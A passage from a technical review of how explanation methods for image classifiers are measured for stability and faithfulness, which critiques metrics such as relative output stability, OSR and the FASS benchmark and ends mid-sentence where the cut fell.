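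*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proposes a raw score of this kind. If $\Delta$ is the average change in the explanation under small random changes to the input, the score is $1/(1 + \Delta)$, so 1 means perfectly stable. The paper counts a low score against the explanation method. However, as Ghorbani and colleagues argued, large changes in the plain gradient come from the network, so high curvature lowers the score even when the method makes no error.

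Researchers have tried to remove the network's contribution to the measured instability by dividing the change in the explanation by some change in the network, by comparing only inputs with similar class scores, or by discarding noisy copies whose predicted label changed. None of these approaches fully separates the explanation method's instability from the network's, and the plain gradient has no instability of its own.

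### Dividing by the change in the network

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, object that the local Lipschitz ratio assumes a network behaves similarly on similar inputs. They give the example of a small network that separates two classes of points arranged in circles. Some noisy copies of a point were given the same predicted class as the original, but their hidden-layer values were far from the original's and close to those of the other class. The network had computed the same label differently, so the explanation should differ. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) repeats the objection.

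Agarwal and colleagues first express the change in the explanation as a fraction of the original, pixel by pixel:

$$\Delta_\Phi = \left\| \frac{\Phi(x') - \Phi(x)}{\Phi(x)} \right\|$$

They then divide it by the change in the input, in the hidden-layer values $h$ or in the list of class scores $S$:

$$\text{RIS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\Delta_\Phi}{\max\left(\left\| \frac{x' - x}{x} \right\|, \, \epsilon\right)}$$

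$$\text{RRS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\Delta_\Phi}{\max\left(\left\| \frac{h(x') - h(x)}{h(x)} \right\|, \, \epsilon\right)}$$

$$\text{ROS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\Delta_\Phi}{\max\big(\| S(x') - S(x) \|, \, \epsilon\big)}$$

These are relative input, representation and output stability. Despite the names, a higher value means a less stable explanation. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. All three formulas use only nearby copies with the same predicted class as the original, so they already exclude changes of decision. The last two denominators are meant to account for subtler changes in the network.

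The choice of denominator can completely change the result. In Dombrowski and colleagues' network with two pixels and two neurons, the inputs $(0.01, -0.012)$ and $(0.01, 0.012)$ have the same score, but the gradient's second entry goes from $-0.71$ to $0.71$. That is a change of 200 per cent, so $\Delta_\Phi = 2$. The second pixel also changes by 200 per cent. The inputs to the two neurons swap values, from about $(-0.0014, 0.0156)$ to $(0.0156, -0.0014)$, which is a relative change of about 12. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, this pair of inputs gives the following ratios:

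| Measure | Change in explanation | Denominator | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative input stability | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Relative representation stability | 2 | 12 | 0.17 |
| Relative output stability | 2 | 0.0001 | 20,000 |

The explanation changed little relative to the change in the network's hidden-layer activations, so it was stable by the hidden-layer measure. It was extremely unstable by the output measure because the score did not change at all. The gradient is exact at both inputs, so the output measure counts a change inside the network as instability in the explanation.

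Relative input stability accounts for changes in the network's behavior only by requiring that the predicted label stay the same. *DynSHAP* (2026), which explains predictions of when an event such as death will occur, reports that two explanation methods had similarly poor relative input stability on one medical dataset. The paper suggests that the model may have overfitted, so that any change to the input drastically changed its predictions, which changed the explanations too. If so, the poor scores reflect a fault in the model.

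The numerator also gives too much weight to pixels with low original scores. In the earlier five-pixel example, copy B's explanation was about 2.2 times as far from the original as copy A's, but $\Delta_\Phi$ is 0.44 for copy A and 3.09 for copy B, a sevenfold difference. Nearly all of copy B's value comes from the pixel with the lowest original score, which rose from 0.05 to 0.20. If that pixel had started at 0.001, it alone would have contributed 199. Agarwal and colleagues use relative changes to compare methods whose scores have different scales, but dividing by the length of the whole explanation would also allow that comparison, without giving the least important pixels so much weight.

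Their experiments used tabular data instead of images, covering credit applicants in Germany, defendants in the United States, and adults classified by income. They explained the predictions of logistic regression and of a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons. For each dataset, they made 50 noisy copies of each of 100 test cases. SmoothGrad was the most stable method on the representation and output measures, by an average of 12.7 per cent. SmoothGrad's own noise had the same setting, 0.05, as the test noise, which may have favoured it.

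Agarwal and colleagues also conclude that the representation and output measures capture stability better than the input measure does, because the input measure gave lower median values for every method. But the three measures have denominators in different units, so a lower value doesn't show that a measure fails to detect instability. They also prove an upper bound on relative input stability in terms of relative representation stability. The proof replaces the entry-by-entry fractions with a change divided by the overall length of the vector, and the two are not generally equal.

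All these measures also need a lot of computation. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that testing Integrated Gradients with 200 steps on 100 images and 50 noisy copies of each takes a million passes through the network. It proposes estimating the noise in a single explanation instead. This takes much less computation, but it cannot replace a direct test, because a grainy heatmap could still be the same after every change to the input.

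### A worse score without a larger change

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, from March 2026, shows how relative output stability can disagree with a simpler measure. It compares three versions of each network: one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training, and one with adversarial training and a smoothing block. After the first group of layers, the block blurs the network's internal feature maps with a Gaussian filter, mixes the blurred maps, and adds the result to the originals. Blurring should remove the fine fluctuations that make the gradient erratic.

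For each dataset, the study compared the three versions on the same 1,000 test images, all of which every version classified correctly. Under Gaussian noise that did not change the prediction, the ordinary networks' explanations were the least similar, as measured by SSIM. Adversarial training raised the similarity and smoothing raised it further, most clearly on Imagenette. The study plots these results as curves without giving the values.

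Relative output stability gave a different order. Lower is better:

| Dataset and explanation | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, plain gradient | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Integrated Gradients | 7.26 | 9.19 | 8.56 |
| CIFAR-10, plain gradient | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients | 4.25 | 4.48 | 4.36 |
| Imagenette, plain gradient | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
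| Imagenette, Integrated Gradients | 5.56 | 5.60 | 5.57 |

Adversarial training worsened the score in all six rows, by at most 27 per cent and by less than 1 per cent on Imagenette with Integrated Gradients. The study concludes that adversarial training can make explanations fluctuate even when the class scores barely change.

A smaller denominator could produce the same result. Suppose noise changes the explanation and the class scores of two networks by these invented amounts:

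| | Ordinary | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| Relative change in explanation | 4 | 3 |
| Change in class scores | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Relative output stability | 8 | 12 |

The second network's explanation changes less, but its ratio is 50 per cent higher because its class scores change only half as much. Adversarial training is designed to make the outputs change less, so the denominator should shrink if the training works. On Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training raised adversarial accuracy from 9.5 to 67.7 per cent.

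Halving every class score in a network doesn't change its labels, accuracy or adversarial accuracy, but it makes the network's explanations look twice as unstable when measured by relative output stability. The relative changes in the explanation stay the same while the changes in the class scores halve, so the measure doubles.

Sparser explanations are another possible cause. Adversarial training concentrated the plain gradient on fewer pixels. This leaves more scores near zero, and $\Delta_\Phi$ divides by those scores. The Gini index is 0 for evenly spread scores and approaches 1 when a single pixel dominates. It rose from 0.54 to 0.74 on Fashion-MNIST, but only from 0.51 to 0.53 on Imagenette, where relative output stability worsened much less. Adversarial accuracy also rose much less on Imagenette, from 1.6 to 12.2 per cent, so the pattern fits both causes.

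Neither cause is proven. The study doesn't report the change in the explanation and the change in the class scores separately, so readers can't tell whether the explanations themselves changed more. On Fashion-MNIST, smoothing lowered the ratio from 13.12 to 11.77 and raised SSIM while leaving sparsity almost unchanged, so it probably made the explanations more stable there. Smoothing had a negligible effect on the ratio for the plain gradient on CIFAR-10.

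In the study, 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision also rated heatmaps. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average trust in the classification was 2.02 with the ordinary network's heatmaps, 3.08 with the adversarially trained network's and 3.14 with smoothing. The students saw heatmaps for single pictures but didn't see how the heatmaps changed under noise, so their ratings can't show which measure of stability is right.

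### Comparing inputs with similar class scores

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, want a measure of explanation methods that does not depend on how well the network was trained or how well it resists attack. They argue that two pictures count as similar only if the network also responds to them similarly. For a photograph $x$ with predicted-class score $f(x)$, they therefore compare it only with pictures $\tilde{x}$ in the set

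$$\mathcal{S} = \big\{ \tilde{x} : \; |f(x) - f(\tilde{x})| \le \tau, \quad \|\tilde{x} - x\| \le r \big\}$$

Output Similarity-based Robustness, or OSR, is the average distance between the explanations:

$$\text{OSR}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x} \sim \mathcal{S}} \big[ \| \Phi(x) - \Phi(\tilde{x}) \| \big]$$

A lower value means greater stability. The motivating example for the change is a CIFAR-10 picture of an aeroplane. Random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel changed the label of about half the noisy copies, and noise of up to 0.06 changed the label of about 85 per cent. The picture may not be typical, since being close to a decision boundary could explain why such a small increase had this effect.

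Kiourti and colleagues find suitable pictures by training a generative adversarial network (GAN) for every photograph. One half of a GAN, the generator, makes pictures from random numbers, while the other half learns to distinguish them from real ones. The "real" pictures are about 1,500 copies of the same photograph, so the generator learns to make close variants of it. Extra terms in the training loss control the label and the class score. Training takes about 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 picture and 3 minutes for a chest X-ray.

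The published formula for the class-score term does not match its purpose. With $g = f(x) - f(\tilde{x})$, it reads

$$\mathcal{L}_y = \begin{cases} |g - \tau| & \text{if } g < \tau \\ 0 & \text{if } g \ge \tau \end{cases}$$

If $\tau$ is 5, the penalty is 5 for a picture whose score is unchanged and zero for one whose score has fallen by 5 or 8. The term therefore pushes the score down without limiting how far it can fall. Kiourti and colleagues nevertheless report differences of up to $\tau$, so either the other loss terms kept the scores within that range or the code differs from the formula.

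Their choice of $\tau$ also weakens the comparison, because it lets the score fall so far that the limit adds little to the same-label requirement. They set $\tau$ high, reasoning that this requirement already limits how far the score can fall. With $\tau$ at 5, as in their example pictures, a photograph's gazelle score could fall from 9.1 to 4.1, well below the runner-up's original score of 6.0.

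Kiourti and colleagues tested OSR on a well-trained and a badly trained network for each of three datasets. They stopped the badly trained ones after one or two passes through the training data:

| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-trained, accuracy (%) | 99.1 | 83.9 | 94.5 |
| Badly trained, accuracy (%) | about 69 | 56.9 | 76.5 |

OSR ranked the explanation methods in the same order for both networks on every dataset, but an older sensitivity measure did not. On CIFAR-10, the older measure ranked Integrated Gradients last for the well-trained network but fourth for the badly trained one. On MNIST, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient swapped first and second place between the two networks. Kiourti and colleagues take OSR's constant order as evidence that it measures the methods and not the network.

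The order of methods could also stay constant because OSR compares raw scores without adjusting for scale, which favours methods with small scores on any network. OSR also compares a picture with generated variants, whereas the older measure uses nearby training pictures, so the constant order might come from the variants and not from the limit on the class score. Noisy copies with unchanged labels would have been a useful control.

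The test also cannot show that stability is independent of adversarial robustness, because Kiourti and colleagues varied accuracy but did not measure adversarial accuracy. Even if the order were perfectly constant, explanations as a whole could still be more stable on one network than on another. The GAN's variants are also a problem for a study of benign noise, because they are not random noise and their quality declines as the difference in class score grows.

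### Keeping only unchanged predictions

The simplest remedy is to discard every altered picture that the classifier labels differently from the original. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, April 2026) bases a benchmark for image classifiers on this rule and also reports retention, the share of altered pictures that keep their label. Agarwal and colleagues' formulas already impose this rule, although Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar claim that existing frameworks do not. *From Movements to Metrics* (2024) also imposes it, applying those formulas to human activity recognition.

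The benchmark covers four networks trained on ImageNet: ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, ConvNeXt-Tiny and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. It tests Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, LIME and GradientSHAP, which averages gradients at random points between a baseline and the picture. It alters each picture in five ways: a 15-degree rotation, a 20-pixel sideways shift, a 50 per cent increase in brightness, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, and strong JPEG compression. The pictures come from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with several objects.

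For each retained picture, the benchmark computes the SSIM of the two heatmaps, their Spearman correlation $\rho$, and the Jaccard overlap $J$ of their 100 highest scores. The Jaccard overlap is the number of entries on both lists divided by the number on either. The overall score is

$$\text{FASS} = \frac{1}{3}\left(\text{SSIM} + \frac{\rho + 1}{2} + J\right)$$

Rescaling the correlation makes the middle term 0.5 when two rankings are unrelated. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar take Integrated Gradients' Spearman component of 0.603 on ImageNet as a sign that the order of the scores is largely preserved, but if they followed their own formula, the actual correlation is only $2 \times 0.603 - 1$, or about 0.21.

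The supplement to *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* gives separate results for Gaussian noise. Averaged over the four networks, they are:

| Dataset | Retention (%) | Integrated Gradients | GradientSHAP | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 71 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| COCO | 76 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.42 |

The ImageNet row is the most informative, because the networks were trained on such photographs and most pictures kept their label. The noise was six times the highest level in Dombrowski and colleagues' main experiments. Grad-CAM leads partly because its heatmaps are coarse. In a typical convolutional network, it computes a 7 by 7 grid of values and stretches that grid over the whole photograph, so small local changes disappear.

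The CIFAR-10 row is hard to interpret. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar enlarged the pictures from 32 to 224 pixels across and kept the networks' original output layer, which has a thousand ImageNet classes instead of CIFAR-10's ten. This mismatch affects which pictures pass the filter, although they argue that it doesn't matter because the same layer classifies both the original and the altered picture. If noise changes the prediction for a picture of a deer from "gazelle" to "impala", the benchmark discards the picture, even though a ten-class network could have predicted "deer" both times. The low retention is therefore due to the unsuitable labels as well as the noise.

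The COCO experiments used a classifier whose output layer had been replaced with one for 80 classes, with no further training on the dataset. The new layer was apparently never trained, so its labels would be arbitrary. The explanations would then show which pixels affect an arbitrary score, and their stability would provide little evidence about explanations of a learned decision.

### Retention rates that do not add up

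Retention under the other alterations is far lower than one would expect. The averages over the four networks, again from the supplement, are as follows:

| Dataset | Rotation (%) | Shift (%) | Brightness (%) | Gaussian noise (%) | JPEG (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 55 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | 71 | under 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35 | 0.2 | 2.3 | 20 | under 0.1 |
| COCO | 58 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | 76 | 3.0 |

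A sideways shift of 20 pixels is 9 per cent of a photograph's width. It would be surprising if this changed the label of more than 999 out of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, since networks of this kind normally train on randomly cropped pictures. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that the black strip left by the shift confuses the networks. But 55 per cent of the photographs kept their label after a 15-degree rotation, which leaves black corners covering about 10 per cent of the picture, slightly more than the strip.

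The COCO figure is even stranger because it is lower than chance would produce. If a network assigns one of 80 labels to every picture, two pictures picked at random will share a label at least 1.25 per cent of the time. A shifted copy got the same label as its original less than 0.1 per cent of the time. Something probably went wrong in the processing or recording of these pictures, but it is not clear from the published description what.

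The published averages also conflict. Each dataset has the same four networks and five alterations, so the mean of the retention averages by alteration should equal the mean of the averages by dataset. The five averages by alteration (30.9, 0.1, 0.8, 34.5 and 1.0 per cent) have a mean of 13.5 per cent, but the three by dataset (63.3 for ImageNet, 11.5 for CIFAR-10 and 28.9 for COCO) have a mean of 34.6 per cent.

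The supplement explains most of the difference. ImageNet's 63.3 per cent is the average for rotation and noise alone, and including all five alterations lowers it to 25.3. The average of 30.9 for rotation can be reproduced only by counting every ImageNet result as zero, and with the actual results it is 49.3. Similarly, the average for Gaussian noise should be 55.8 instead of 34.5. Across all 60 combinations of network, dataset and alteration, average retention is about 21 per cent.

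A retention rate below 0.1 per cent leaves fewer than ten of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures, which contradicts Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's statement that every condition retained at least 553 pairs. These small groups count as much as the large ones in the overall scores. On ImageNet, three of the five alterations each leave fewer than 40 of 40,000 photographs per network, yet together they carry 60 per cent of the weight in a method's average.

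The stability scores are inconsistent too. In the main paper, Integrated Gradients scores 0.457 on ImageNet, but the supplement's results average 0.530. The overall mean of 0.509 on Gajjar's web page for *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* agrees with the supplement. The results for Gaussian noise on ImageNet do not depend on the tiny groups, but even they are provisional until somebody repeats the experiment.

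Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's conclusion about rotation has a different weakness. They find explanations less stable under rotation than under noise, and infer that tests with noise alone overestimate stability. But when the photograph rotates, the gazelle moves, and a faithful heatmap should move with it. They compare heatmaps pixel by pixel and describe no step that rotates the second one back. A heatmap that followed the gazelle perfectly would therefore get a lower stability score, even though the benchmark is meant to avoid confusing a faithful response with instability.

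An unchanged label is also a weak condition. If noise cuts the gazelle's lead over the runner-up from 3.1 to 0.1, the picture passes the filter even though its predicted label has nearly changed. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar mention a stricter filter on confidence but do not test it. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026), a study of systems that detect attacks on computer networks, uses such a filter, accepting an altered input only if the predicted class stays the same and the model's confidence stays about the same.

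Filtering can also bias a comparison between networks. It keeps many difficult pictures for a network that withstands noise well, but only those with large margins for a fragile one. If explanations are more stable for easy pictures, the comparison will favor the fragile network. Comparing the networks only on pictures that pass the filter for both corrects this.

### What belongs to the network and what to the method

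The gradient can change even when the label, the confidence and the class scores stay the same, as in the rippled classifier. Holding the network's behaviour completely fixed would mean holding its slope fixed too, and then the plain gradient could not change at all, so all of the plain gradient's instability comes from the network.

Other methods add some instability of their own. SmoothGrad and LIME use random samples, so two runs on the same photograph can differ. An experimenter can measure this variation directly by repeating the explanation on the same photograph. LIME's bins and the baseline of Integrated Gradients can also contribute. For these methods, it makes sense to ask how much of the change in an explanation comes from the method.

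Removing the network's share can also discard useful information. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that a gradient tells the reader more about a classifier if its local stability is also known. Suppose the gradient changes by at most $\lambda$ times the distance moved, anywhere within a distance $r$ of the photograph. The score at any input $x'$ in that range is then close to a straight-line prediction:

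$$\big| f(x') - f(x) - \nabla f(x) \cdot (x' - x) \big| \le \tfrac{1}{2} \lambda r^2$$

With $\lambda = 2$ and $r = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.01. Without the limit $\lambda$, the gradient describes the score only at the photograph itself. A raw measure of change is therefore right for a reader who wants to know how far a heatmap applies, regardless of whether the network or the method limits its range.

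Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair*, go further and argue that stability never belongs to the network alone. They compared three networks that classify chest X-rays, all scoring above 99 per cent on a standard measure of accuracy (the area under the ROC curve). They report that the networks' stability rankings reversed between explanation methods. InceptionV3 came first with LayerCAM and DenseNet201 came first with Grad-CAM++, though both methods are relatives of Grad-CAM. InceptionV3's stability score was 17.3 per cent lower with Grad-CAM++ than with LayerCAM.

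The ImageNet results for Gaussian noise show a similar reversal: the vision transformer is the most stable of the four networks with Integrated Gradients, at 0.768, but the least stable with Grad-CAM, at 0.822. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar conclude that stability depends mainly on the method, because the differences between methods are larger than those between networks. A ranking of networks by one method may still not hold for another. Anyone who compares two classifiers should name the method and report changes in the explanation and in the class scores separately.

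## The view that stability has little worth without faithfulness

A heatmap can stay the same under every kind of noise and still misrepresent what the network relied on, so even an accurate measure of instability cannot establish whether a stable heatmap is worth having. Researchers who make this point want to judge explanations by several properties together, and most of them put faithfulness first. Their view is well supported. The gradients of very accurate networks can highlight pixels that the networks ignore, and averaging, a common way to stabilise a heatmap, can make the heatmap describe a smoother network than the one in use.

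### The case for requiring stability

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set three requirements for an explanation: stability, faithfulness and explicitness. An explicit explanation is one that a person can understand immediately. Stability matters in practice because, like the doctor with two tissue images, someone who gets different reasons for almost identical cases cannot act on either.

There is also a mathematical reason, which comes from linear models. These are easy to interpret because each weight is the same for every input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola keep the linear form but let the weights depend on the input:

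$$f(x) = \theta_1(x)\,x_1 + \dots + \theta_d(x)\,x_d$$

The form alone guarantees nothing, since a neural network that computes the weights can make this model as complicated as any other. Differentiating it shows what stability adds:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} = \theta_j(x) + \sum_i x_i \, \frac{\partial \theta_i}{\partial x_j}$$

If the weights hardly change near the photograph, the sum is small and each weight is close to the slope of the score. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore penalise the gap between the weights and the slope during training. Stability makes the explanation more faithful here, but only because the weighted pixels must also add up to the score. A heatmap computed after training for an ordinary network need not satisfy any such condition.

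*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) claims more broadly that robust interpretations should help uncover faithful ones, but this can't be true of stability alone.

### Stable heatmaps that ignore the network

The constant explanation that Yeh and colleagues warn about can look plausible even though it doesn't depend on the network. If it puts a bright spot in the middle of every photograph, the spot will often fall on the subject, because photographers tend to centre their subjects. Heatmaps that traced the outlines in each photograph, also without using the network, would look even more convincing, and faint noise would barely change them.

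Yeh and colleagues therefore pair their sensitivity measure with a measure of infidelity:

$$\text{INFD}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I \cdot \Phi(x) - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $I$ is a random change subtracted from the picture. The first term is the drop in score that the explanation predicts, and the second is the actual drop. For the score $f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2$, the gradient $(3, 1)$ predicts every drop exactly, so its infidelity is zero. A constant explanation of $(2, 2)$ predicts a drop of 2 when either pixel falls by 1, but the actual drops are 3 and 1. If the two changes are equally likely, its infidelity is 1. Both explanations are perfectly stable, so only infidelity distinguishes them.

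A more faithful explanation can be less stable. On ImageNet, Yeh and colleagues tested an explanation that they had optimised to predict the effect of removing square patches. Its infidelity was lower than that of gradient times input (0.04 against 0.25), but its max-sensitivity was higher (1.33 against 1.16). The low infidelity was expected, because the test removed the same kind of patches. On MNIST, the same kind of explanation had the best values for both measures.

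They also checked whether people could use the explanations. They trained two networks on pictures that showed a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. One network relied on the animal and the other on the caption, and both were more than 95 per cent accurate. Sixteen people then had to infer from heatmaps which half a network used. Each type of heatmap appeared in 32 trials:

| Explanation | Infidelity | Correct answers (%) |
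|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.55 | 47 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.38 | 50 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.35 | 53 |
| Optimised for removing one half | 0.00 | 88 |

Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the three standard methods were no use for this task. SmoothGrad produced 16 correct answers and the plain gradient 15. The last method had an advantage because Yeh and colleagues had optimised it for the distinction that the participants had to make.

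### Scrambling the weights

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and others proposed a test of whether a heatmap depends on the network. An experimenter computes a heatmap, replaces trained weights with random numbers, and computes the heatmap again. If it stays the same, as it does for the bright spot and the outline tracer, it doesn't depend on those weights and fails the test.

Yeh and colleagues ran a version of this test on ResNet-50, scrambling only the last layer. They report these rank correlations between the heatmaps before and after:

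| Explanation | Signed scores | Absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Plain gradient with SmoothGrad | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Optimised for square patches | 0.13 | 0.28 |

They conclude that every method passes with signed scores but that most correlations are high with absolute values. The high values do not show that the gradient ignores the network, since it is exact for both the trained and the scrambled version. If $h_j$ are the values entering the last layer and $v_j$ are that layer's weights for the predicted class, the gradient is

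$$\nabla f(x) = \sum_j v_j \, \nabla h_j(x)$$

Scrambling changes the weights $v_j$ but leaves every $\nabla h_j$ unchanged. A pixel that strongly affects many of the $h_j$ will usually have a large gradient in both networks, though perhaps with a different sign. A moderate correlation can therefore come from the $\nabla h_j$ that the two networks share.

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) summarises earlier tests as favouring the plain gradient over Integrated Gradients. The two differ by at most 0.04 in Yeh and colleagues' results, so which method does better may depend on which layers the experimenter scrambles and how the scores are processed.

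*Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) treats sensitivity to the network's weights as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A method that produced a new random heatmap for every picture would easily pass the weight-scrambling test, but it would fail any test of stability.

### Deleting the highest-scoring pixels

A removal test compares the scores with the network's behaviour by deleting the highest-scoring pixels and measuring how far the probability of the predicted class falls. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measure faithfulness as the correlation between such drops and the scores.

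A photograph with blacked-out pixels looks unlike anything in the training data, so the probability may fall because of the blacked-out areas rather than the loss of evidence. Sara Hooker and others therefore deleted the pixels from the training pictures too, and retrained the network. According to Shah and colleagues, several explanation methods, including the plain gradient, did no better on this test than a random ranking of the pixels.

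Shah and colleagues' own test, DiffROAR, compares the pixels with the largest gradients to those with the smallest:

$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{Acc}(\text{top } k\%) - \text{Acc}(\text{bottom } k\%)$$

Each accuracy comes from a new network, trained and tested on pictures in which only the named pixels remain and the rest are zero. If the top 10 per cent of pixels allow an accuracy of 70 per cent and the bottom 10 per cent allow 60, the result is 10 points. A random ranking gives zero on average. Shah and colleagues averaged five runs for each setting and compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks:

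| Dataset | Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | Two hidden layers | Positive | Positive, about 10 to 30 points higher at $k = 10$ |
| Fashion-MNIST | Two hidden layers | No better than random for most $k$ | Positive |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | Negative for $k$ below 40 | Mostly positive |
| ImageNet-10 (ten broad classes) | ResNet-18 | Negative for $k$ below 40 | Mostly positive |

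On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, the pixels with the smallest gradients in the ordinary networks were more useful for classification than those with the largest. Allowing larger changes to the images during adversarial training increased the DiffROAR values on all four datasets.

However, retraining weakens the inference about the original network, because DiffROAR shows which pixels a new network can learn from, and the original may have used others. To settle this, Shah and colleagues built a dataset in which they knew where the evidence was.

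### Accurate networks whose gradients highlight the wrong half

Each picture in their dataset, BlockMNIST, consists of two blocks stacked in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains the same kind of square pattern in every picture and gives no information about the class. Ordinary and adversarially trained networks both reached 99.99 per cent accuracy. Blacking out the uninformative block changed almost none of their predictions, which shows that they relied on the digit.

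The ordinary networks' gradients nevertheless highlighted both blocks, while the adversarially trained networks' gradients highlighted only the digit. When Shah and colleagues always put the digit on top, the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted only the digit too. They conclude that gradients in the original dataset "leak" features from other pictures, meaning that they highlight the lower block because the digit appears there in other pictures.

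The gradient is mathematically correct in these cases. The network has to respond to strokes in either block, so changing pixels in the uninformative block can change the score. The gradient measures the effect of such a change rather than what determined the present prediction. An explanation can therefore be faithful to the network's slope without being faithful to its reliance on particular pixels.

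A simplified dataset makes this easy to calculate. Each input has ten numbers. One of the first five equals the label, which is $+1$ or $-1$, and the other nine numbers are zero. The linear classifier

$$f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$$

is always right. Its gradient is 1 for the first five numbers and 0 for the rest, whatever the input. The explanation is perfectly stable and the classifier perfectly accurate, but the explanation doesn't show which of the five numbers carried the label.

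Shah and colleagues proved that an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer can behave in the same way, and they observed this behavior in a trained network with 10,000 hidden neurons. Adversarial training with changes of up to 0.35 made the gradient single out the right number. Multiplying the linear classifier's gradient by the input would also single out that number, because the other four numbers are zero in this dataset.

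Adversarial training, which gave Bansal and colleagues' networks more stable gradients, also made gradients more faithful in these tests. Yeh and colleagues report that it lowered both sensitivity and infidelity. Stability and faithfulness can therefore improve together, but robustness and faithfulness do not always do so. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) studies training that discourages networks from using shortcuts, which are irrelevant cues that happen to accompany the label. One training objective made networks more robust when the shortcuts changed but made their explanations less faithful. However, this is robustness to changes in shortcuts, not to noise or attacks.

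### When smoothing describes a different network

SmoothGrad in effect computes the gradient of a blurred score, so its heatmap describes the deployed network only to the extent that blurring leaves the gradient unchanged. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) uses the same idea to design other smoothing methods.

The one-feature network from earlier, whose slope drops from 1 to 0 at $x = 1$, shows what can happen. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, SmoothGrad gives the following values:

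| Input | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.54 |
| 1.01 | 0 | 0.46 |

Moving from one input to the other changes the plain gradient by 1 and SmoothGrad by only 0.08. But SmoothGrad's values, 0.54 and 0.46, are slopes of the blurred network, and the deployed network never has either slope.

Some loss of this kind is unavoidable for any method that is supposed to match the gradient. If an explanation differs from the gradient by at most $e$ at both inputs, the triangle inequality gives

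$$\|\Phi(x') - \Phi(x)\| \ge \|\nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x)\| - 2e$$

To reduce the change from 1 to 0.08, an explanation must therefore be wrong by at least 0.46 at one of the inputs, which is exactly SmoothGrad's error here. For a quadratic score, exact averaging leaves the gradient unchanged, so SmoothGrad is faithful to the gradient but no more stable.

Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove a trade-off of this kind for SmoothGrad and report supporting experiments with six explanation methods and four network designs. They also argue that a model's robustness determines that of its explanations, so a robust model is enough to ensure robust explanations. The rippled classifier is a counterexample if "robust" means only that predictions withstand attack and the explanation is the plain gradient, so the claim needs a stronger condition on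 the model.

Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, define fidelity as closeness to the unsmoothed explanation. Their upper bound on SmoothGrad's error is proportional to $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values, so doubling the noise level $\sigma$ doubles the bound. The bound cannot hold for every input of a ReLU network, because just below $x = 1$ in the one-feature network, the error is about 0.5 however small $\sigma$ is.

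The stability that Ye and Farnia study is also different. They measure how much heatmaps change when the network is trained on different data, and they note that this stability does not imply robustness to changes in the input. They recommend less smoothing for finding the cause of a particular error and more smoothing for discovering general patterns in the data.

Yeh and colleagues found the opposite of a trade-off. SmoothGrad lowered the infidelity of the plain gradient on MNIST from 4.12 to 1.84, and that of gradient times input on CIFAR-10 from 15.99 to 13.94. On ImageNet, the improvement for gradient times input was only from 0.25 to 0.24. They also prove that smoothing multiplies the average infidelity by at most

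$$\frac{C_2}{1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}}$$

where $C_1$ is small if the network's response varies much less between noisy copies than the explanation's predictions do, and $C_2$ is small if errors in those predictions cancel. The published theorem allows $C_1$ up to about 0.71, but above 0.25 this factor is negative, which is impossible for an average of squared errors. The guarantee therefore needs the stricter limit.

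The disagreement comes largely from the size of the changes used to test faithfulness. For the one-feature network at $x = 0.99$, suppose the input rises or falls by the same amount with equal probability. The infidelity is then:

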